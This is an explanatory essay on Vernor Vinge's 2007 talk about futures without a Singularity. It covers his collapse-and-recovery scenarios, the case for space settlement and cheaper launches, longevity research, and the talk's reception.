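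Wikipedia still works, but it is a favourable example because its editors share one task, keep a record of every change and can undo damage in seconds. Few political arguments have any of these advantages, and a network that instantly rewards helpful answers can reward popular lies just as fast. Vinge saw a related danger if a government walled off its part of the network. A large country could then develop a nationalistic populism strong enough to overwhelm the policies of the government that had encouraged it.

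Billions more people have come online since 2007, but great-power politics has not become wiser as a result. SIPRI quotes Korda on a "drift towards authoritarianism in some nuclear-armed states", which makes it less safe to assume that leaders will get accurate information in a crisis. This counts against the idea that communication alone produces the wisdom Vinge's scenario depends on, and a network can't supply the hope it also depends on. It doesn't refute the scenario, which covers thousands of years.

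In an interview with the libertarian science fiction newsletter Prometheus (1999), Vinge said that if technology levelled off, even a stable utopia might not last long if its people had nowhere else to settle. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* contains a civilisation of hundreds of millions of educated people who have studied thousands of years of other societies' mistakes. They keep making their economy more efficient, with smaller reserves and tighter schedules, until a minor breakdown can spread everywhere. Interest groups also use their freedom to win special rules, and the society becomes rigid. Traders from other stars help to rescue it, but Vinge raised the discouraging possibility that a perfect rescue would only put the society back on course for the same disaster.

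### The Wheel of Time

This is how a Golden Age could turn into The Wheel of Time. Vinge based the scenario on the fact that nature is dynamic and human technology can cause terrible destruction. In it, even the best planning cannot prevent a "megadisaster" from sooner or later destroying civilisation or severely damaging it. The survivors rebuild, and eventually another disaster strikes.

He admitted that people have hardly any knowledge of these cycles, though he thought the worst of them might well leave no survivors. He said we don't know how many people would die in each one, how much technology would be lost or how long it would last. The books he listed differ even on whether a first recovery is possible. In *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954), the geochemist Harrison Brown doubted that industrial civilisation could rise again after using up the easily reached ores and fuels. In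 *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought that the United States could rebuild its economy after losing tens of millions of people. Vinge asked for "more and better references".

The third book on the list was *A Deepness in the Sky*, where "archeologists and software dumpster divers are the most enduringly important players". They dig through old code as Vinge had described at USENIX, but on a grand scale. Such salvage makes sense because a large program takes years to write but almost no effort to copy, so a single surviving copy can restore it if somebody still has a machine to run it. Groce, a computer scientist who reviewed the novel, called it the most prominent work of science fiction with software engineering as a major topic.

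In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge described a library used by characters in a later novel, *The Children of the Sky*. Hobbyists who study how to raise a society from medieval technology to spaceflight compiled it over thousands of years. They found that a society can skip whole stages of technological history, but that the shortcuts carry a risk. For example, one character runs a planet's telephones through her spaceship, which leaves the network with a single point of failure.

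Vinge made his fullest case for recovery in an interview that *Wired* published in March 2012 as *Vernor Vinge Is Optimistic About the Collapse of Civilization* and the magazine Lightspeed published as *Vernor Vinge*. He thought people would be surprised by how fast civilization recovered, mainly because the survivors would know it could be done, while early humans spent tens of thousands of years without that knowledge. He also rejected the argument that earlier generations have already mined everything within easy reach. Mining concentrates metals, so the ruins of cities would be richer than most natural ores, and they would contain finished steel beams that a primitive society could not make.

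Fossil fuels were his main exception, because people burn them instead of concentrating them. A ruined ecosystem would also be hard to replace. Even so, he had come to agree with the novelist David Weber that, as long as some people survived a crash, parts of the world would return to the technology of 1800 to 1900 within one lifetime. Population would take much longer to recover. If one per cent of eight billion people survived and their numbers grew by one per cent a year, returning to eight billion would take more than 460 years.

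Weber's estimate conflicts with the exception for fossil fuels, since nineteenth-century industry ran on coal. Charcoal can smelt iron and rivers can drive turbines, but forests and rivers limit how much industry a region can support. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill was also fairly optimistic about recovery, but he too worried about fuel. He argued for leaving easily mined coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it. The problem gets worse with each collapse, because people can reuse the previous civilisation's steel but not the coal it burned. Survivors' knowledge could also fade if the first few generations are too busy farming to teach engineering.

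The *Wired* headline makes Vinge sound more cheerful than he was. He told Lightspeed that he and the interviewer would almost certainly die in even a mild collapse, and that there might be disasters "that nobody ever climbs out of". The risk of extinction grows with repeated collapses. If each had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty.

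Civilisations can also collapse gradually. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that it is unhelpful to concentrate on sudden catastrophes that could kill everyone at once, because there are other paths to disaster. The overstretched civilisation in Vinge's novel is an example of a slower path, which planners would miss if they watched only for sudden catastrophes.

### How Vinge ranked the scenarios

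The only direct comparison in Vinge's notes, which he made twice, is that The Wheel of Time is "much more plausible" than The Golden Age. Arithmetic supports this, because The Golden Age requires civilisation to avoid a crippling disaster for something like 20,000 years. If the risk is 1 per cent per century, the chance of getting through 200 centuries is about 13 per cent. To make the odds better than even, people would have to keep the risk below about a third of 1 per cent per century, for longer than any state or institution has lasted.

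Vinge's ranking of A Return to MADness is less clear. The notes call a return to MAD "very plausible" but never compare it directly with The Wheel of Time. Brand, however, reports that Vinge thought the Wheel the most likely of the three. Neither source gives a numerical probability for any of them.

Brand's ranking need not conflict with the 2013 essay, which put MAD war first among all threats, because the essay was about the next few decades and weighed destructiveness as well as likelihood. In the talk, Vinge introduced his long-range scenarios with the words "Suppose humankind survives the 21st century", which excludes a war that kills everyone before 2100. A nuclear war could also lead to either scenario. If enough people survive to rebuild, the war is the first turn of the Wheel, and it belongs to MADness only if the survivors die out. Vinge was confident that humanity would recover,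 which makes the Wheel more likely and MADness less likely in his view.

These judgements apply only if the Singularity does not happen, an outcome Vinge did not expect. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a long human future without a Singularity is 20 per cent, and the Wheel accounts for 60 per cent of such futures, then the overall chance of the Wheel is 12 per cent, even though it is the most likely of the three. Success in AI research would lower the 20 per cent without changing the order of the scenarios. Nuclear war, however, threatens humanity whether or not AI research succeeds.

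## Vinge's advice and how the talk was received

Vinge had to rank his scenarios by judgement because nobody had the data to do better. He wrote in his notes that "Who knows?" had become a catchphrase of the talk, often applied to the most serious questions. He could not say how dangerous MAD really is, or how soon technology might give "irritable individuals" the power to kill everyone. Most of his advice was about how humanity could find the answers to such questions and survive the process.

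### One experiment

Scenario planning helps with such questions, but Vinge thought broad experience was a wonderful tool for anyone lucky enough to have it. People can learn which recreational drugs are deadly from what happened to others who took them. The risks of diet and exercise are harder to judge from one person's life, but people can turn to the Framingham study, in which researchers have followed thousands of residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 to see who develops heart disease. Humanity can't study civilisations this way because it has "essentially one experiment to observe".

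Suppose that living with nuclear weapons carries either a 1 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of ruin each century (both figures are invented). A single civilisation that survives the century learns little about which figure is right, because its chance of surviving was 99 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second. Among a hundred separate civilisations, about one would fall in the first case and about thirty in the second, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

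Vinge considered experimenting on Earth, where people in a Golden Age could try different population sizes and lifespans gently, one after another. But they could never be sure they were living in a Golden Age, or that the next experiment would not destroy civilisation.

He therefore called self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth "humanity's best hope for long-term survival", and credited the physicists Stephen Hawking and Freeman Dyson, along with Martin Rees, with reviving the idea. Over the centuries, thousands of settlements might develop their own histories and share their experience by radio, using technology no better than that of the 1980s. He said he was not proposing settlement as an alternative to the Singularity or a way of avoiding it.

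The settlements would also be insurance. For example, if five settlements each had a 20 per cent chance of collapsing in a given century, and the risks were independent, the chance of all five collapsing in that century would be 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, about once in 3,000 centuries. If 5 percentage points of each settlement's 20 per cent risk came instead from a single disaster that would destroy them all, the chance of losing all five would rise to about 5 per cent, more than 150 times as high.

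Distance protects against asteroid strikes and most plagues. It gives less protection against a war between settlements or a hostile superhuman AI, and the radio links used to share useful experience could also spread malicious software. A settlement that imports its medicines and computer chips would not safeguard humanity against the loss of Earth, because it would die soon afterward. The Framingham comparison also has limits, since a handful of very different habitats would provide much less reliable evidence than thousands of residents of one town.

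### Would settling space make extinction more likely?

Vinge listed four objections to space settlement. He thought the first, that it would distract people from repairing the Earth, was "beyond logical debate". In 2008 he added that anyone who trusted "the kindly disposition of Mother Earth" was ignoring twentieth-century science. He dismissed this objection too readily. Natural hazards are a good reason to settle space eventually, but money is limited, and spending it on arms control or shelters might do more for survival this century.

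Vinge replied "True" to the objection that somebody else might already be using the real estate. In an interview for Norwescon, a science fiction convention, he called Fermi's paradox a very practical question and compared it with speculation about humanity's own future. The paradox is the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens. One possible answer is that civilisations rarely last long enough to spread, which would make his plan less likely to succeed.

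Critics also say that the solar system has no other suitable home for a civilisation and that the stars are too far away. Vinge answered that civilisations in the asteroid belt might have more potential wealth than those on Earth, and that over tens of thousands of years "the stars are NOT too far", even at fairly low speeds. His second claim depends on how low the speed is, since a ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in a little over 400 years, but one travelling at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe would take about 75,000 years, longer than the entire future period shown on Vinge's graph.

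The remaining objection was that a real space programme would be dangerous in the short term, and he took this more seriously. He conceded that cheap access to space "is very close to having a WMD capability" (weapons of mass destruction), but hoped the risk would be small and temporary. In the 2012 *Wired* interview, which a blog reposted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), he explained that anything moving at orbital speed has a lot of kinetic energy, and a large object would have enough to devastate a city.

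The danger depends heavily on the object's size. In low orbit, each kilogram carries about as much energy as seven kilograms of TNT, so a 100-tonne load carries less than a kiloton. Matching the Hiroshima bomb would take about 2,000 tonnes. But a rocky asteroid 100 metres across, arriving at 20 kilometres a second, would release at least 50 megatons. Vinge expected close surveillance of massive objects near the Earth and the Moon, and called the dangers "relatively mild".

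The political scientist Daniel Deudney disagrees. He argues in his book *Dark Skies* that expansion into space will make human survival less likely, according to Roy's (2020) review for Centauri Dreams, the site that had welcomed Vinge's talk thirteen years earlier. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the main dangers in the book as nuclear weapons and, perhaps more importantly, the manipulation of asteroids' paths. Anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also direct one towards it.

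Deudney's case is also political. According to the space-policy scholar Bleddyn Bowen, Deudney accuses space enthusiasts of discounting "the potential for violence and totalitarianism". Settlers would have their own interests and perhaps their own weapons, and a government that controls its people's air has unusual power over them. The online magazine Futurism reported that Deudney lists six threats, the main one being the military use of equipment for settling other worlds. It also reported that he wants humanity to give up settlement until there is peace on Earth.

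Bayesian Investor's review *Dark Skies* (2023), written by a self-described adversary of Deudney, praises most of Deudney's book as accurate scholarship but finds little support for the prediction that his policies would turn out better. Waiting to settle space also leaves humanity exposed on one planet, and Deudney's condition becomes a permanent ban if peace on Earth never comes.

Vinge and Deudney agree that settling space is risky, but disagree about whether it would later reduce the risk to civilisation. At a 1 per cent risk of ending each century, as in the Golden Age example, a civilisation on one planet has a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 centuries. If settling space adds a one-time 5 per cent risk and then cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent a century, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. But if rivalry between worlds raises the risk to 2 per cent a century, the chance falls below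 2 per cent.

In 2013 Vinge ranked MAD as the top threat, but only for as long as humanity was "confined to a volume smaller than the scope of our weapons". Spreading out would solve this only if people moved outwards faster than the reach of their weapons grew, which is hard when the same engines can carry both. Vinge's case is stronger across interstellar distances, because an attack would take centuries and gain the attacker very little. Deudney's worry is reasonable within the solar system.

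### The price of reaching orbit

Vinge admired the space programme up to about 1980, when engineers and explorers set up useful satellites and surveyed the solar system. He complained that the cost of reaching low Earth orbit then stayed at $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram. At such prices missions could carry very little, and their payloads had to be so compact and reliable that they were enormously expensive themselves. He urged people to reject any major human spaceflight programme that did not first make launch at least ten times cheaper.

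Brand reported that Vinge called "present-day NASA" a "gold-plated sham". In the notes, Vinge made a narrower complaint, using a similar phrase for "talk of humans-in-space" while launch costs stayed so high.

A tenfold cut from Vinge's range would mean $500 to $1,000 a kilogram, or roughly $800 to $1,600 after inflation since 2007. New Space Economy, a trade website, reports that SpaceX's 2026 price sheet lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million, with a maximum load of 22,000 kilograms. That is about $3,360 a kilogram, two to five times cheaper than Vinge's range in real terms. This is a best case, because carrying the maximum load requires discarding the whole rocket, and New Space Economy points out that customers rarely fill one.

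Small customers have gained less. In February 2026, SpaceX charged $350,000 to carry up to 50 kilograms on a shared flight and $7,000 for each additional kilogram, according to New Space Economy. That rate is still within the range Vinge complained about, without adjusting for inflation.

Claims of bigger savings often start from a higher baseline. Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* cites SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, which puts NASA's historical average at about $18,500 a kilogram. The Falcon 9 price is less than a fifth of that, even without adjusting for inflation.

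SpaceX's much larger rocket, Starship, could meet Vinge's target. Live in the Future calculated that a $90 million launch carrying 100 to 150 tonnes would cost $600 to $900 a kilogram. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026) reported that Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 satellites. The upper stage then splashed down in the Pacific, tipped over and exploded. SpaceX had caught the first stage at the launch pad four times on earlier flights, but had never tried to catch the upper stage. On the next flight, in November, it called off a planned catch of the first stage, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. The low price remains a projection until SpaceX routinely flies full loads at that cost.

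Vinge didn't know which launch technology would win, but thought the right incentives would determine that. He suggested prizes like the X Prize, and promises by governments or large companies to buy a certain tonnage each year, for a set number of years, from anyone who could meet a given price. He also wanted NASA to return to the kind of basic enabling research done by its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. He feared that the most likely route was a military arms race, which he "highly deprecated".

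The purchase guarantee comes closest to what happened. In December 2008, NASA ordered twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX for $1.6 billion, although it set no target price per kilogram. In its prospectus, SpaceX credits lower launch costs to its own engineering, its practice of making most parts itself, and its first landing of a Falcon 9 booster in 2015. The two explanations are compatible, because a young company needs customers while it learns to reuse rockets. The X Prize, which a team won in 2004, rewarded a brief trip to the edge of space and did little to lower the cost of reaching orbit.

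SpaceX then became its own largest customer, a route that Vinge had not listed. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, found that only 43 of the 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025 were for outside customers. Many of the others carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Sacra names the Pentagon and NASA as the main sources of SpaceX's outside launch revenue, so military money matters too, but this falls short of the arms race Vinge feared.

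Nobody has yet built a self-sufficient settlement. NASA plans to use a version of Starship to land two astronauts on the Moon in 2028 and bring them back.

### Young old people

Vinge's other recommendation was research on prolongevity, a long extension of healthy, youthful life. He wrote, "[Young] Old People are good for the future of Humanity!" Brand presented this as a policy for the Golden Age, but Vinge thought it applied to most of his scenarios.

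His first reason was self-interest. People who expect to be alive in 500 years have a stake in what happens then for their own sake as well as their descendants'. They would also eventually remember the distant past firsthand. Vinge suggested that the earliest humans benefited similarly from the "very old" members of their tribes, who were aged 35 to 65.

Vinge rejected the objection that large numbers of old people would deaden society, because it depends on them being as frail and tired as old people are today. But their vigour would strengthen another objection, that long-lived elites would hold on to their wealth and power. A fortune that grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation becomes 19 times as large in a century and about 370 times as large in two. Death and inheritance now break up many fortunes, and a dictator's death is often the only chance to replace him.

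In *A singularity sensation* (Costello, 2012), an interview for Stanford's medical magazine, Vinge observed that old people already have most of the money but lack the energy to use it. He thought that if the average 80-year-old became as alert and energetic as a 50-year-old, society could change drastically and anyone under 50 "would probably be peeved". He reassured the young that they could eventually do better, and argued that advice from people aged 200 or 300 would make humanity more stable and more likely to survive.

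Vinge didn't explain how a society could get advice from very old people without also giving them control. Term limits and inheritance-style taxes on the living might help, but the old would have to vote for them. He admitted that nobody knows what "young very old people" would be like. A single civilisation would again have only one experiment, and if it went badly, it would be hard to reverse without taking the longevity treatment away from people who depended on it.

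In the *Wired* interview, Vinge said that lives of a thousand years would do society "a great deal of good", but he feared that after 100,000 years an ordinary human mind might become a "repeating tape loop".

### How people responded

The talk interested mostly people who already followed Vinge or the subject. The next day, Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar exploration, took up his case for space settlements and cheaper launches. It quoted his answer about the distance of the stars but left out his concession about weapons. The technology blog NextBigFuture covered his advice on space and longevity. IEET's *Vinge* (2007), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, described the talk in a single sentence, which wrongly suggested that some of Vinge's scenarios included a Singularity.

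Some readers rejected the premise, and after KurzweilAI reprinted the notes, people on its forum argued over whether the Singularity could fail at all. On the website MetaFilter, adrianhon (2007) started a discussion with the post *Cyberspace, the Singularity, Belief Circles, oh my!*. There, a listener called lodurr objected to Vinge's "utter conviction" that the Singularity would happen, and proposed a rule that futurists who call something inevitable are probably wrong. Vinge had not called it inevitable, and adrianhon pointed out that the notes give plenty of reasons why it might not happen. Another commenter, meehawl, thought expensive energy was a likelier obstacle than bad software, and compared the modern world with medieval Europe and China before their crises.

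In 2012, Vinge told *Wired* that he was "very proud of that talk", partly because it gave a plausible account of how his own prediction might fail. He continued to think about catastrophe, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a piece from the same year called "The Disaster Stack".

Vinge died on 20 March 2024. Tributes mainly celebrated his fiction and the idea of the Singularity. In *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith called him his favourite science fiction author. Scholars appear to have rarely cited the 2007 talk, and few people have used it in the debates about AI since his death. Its ideas have probably reached more people through his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, which Vinge said shared the talk's background. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the novel, notes that the characters call the things they have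 learned they cannot have "Failed Dreams".
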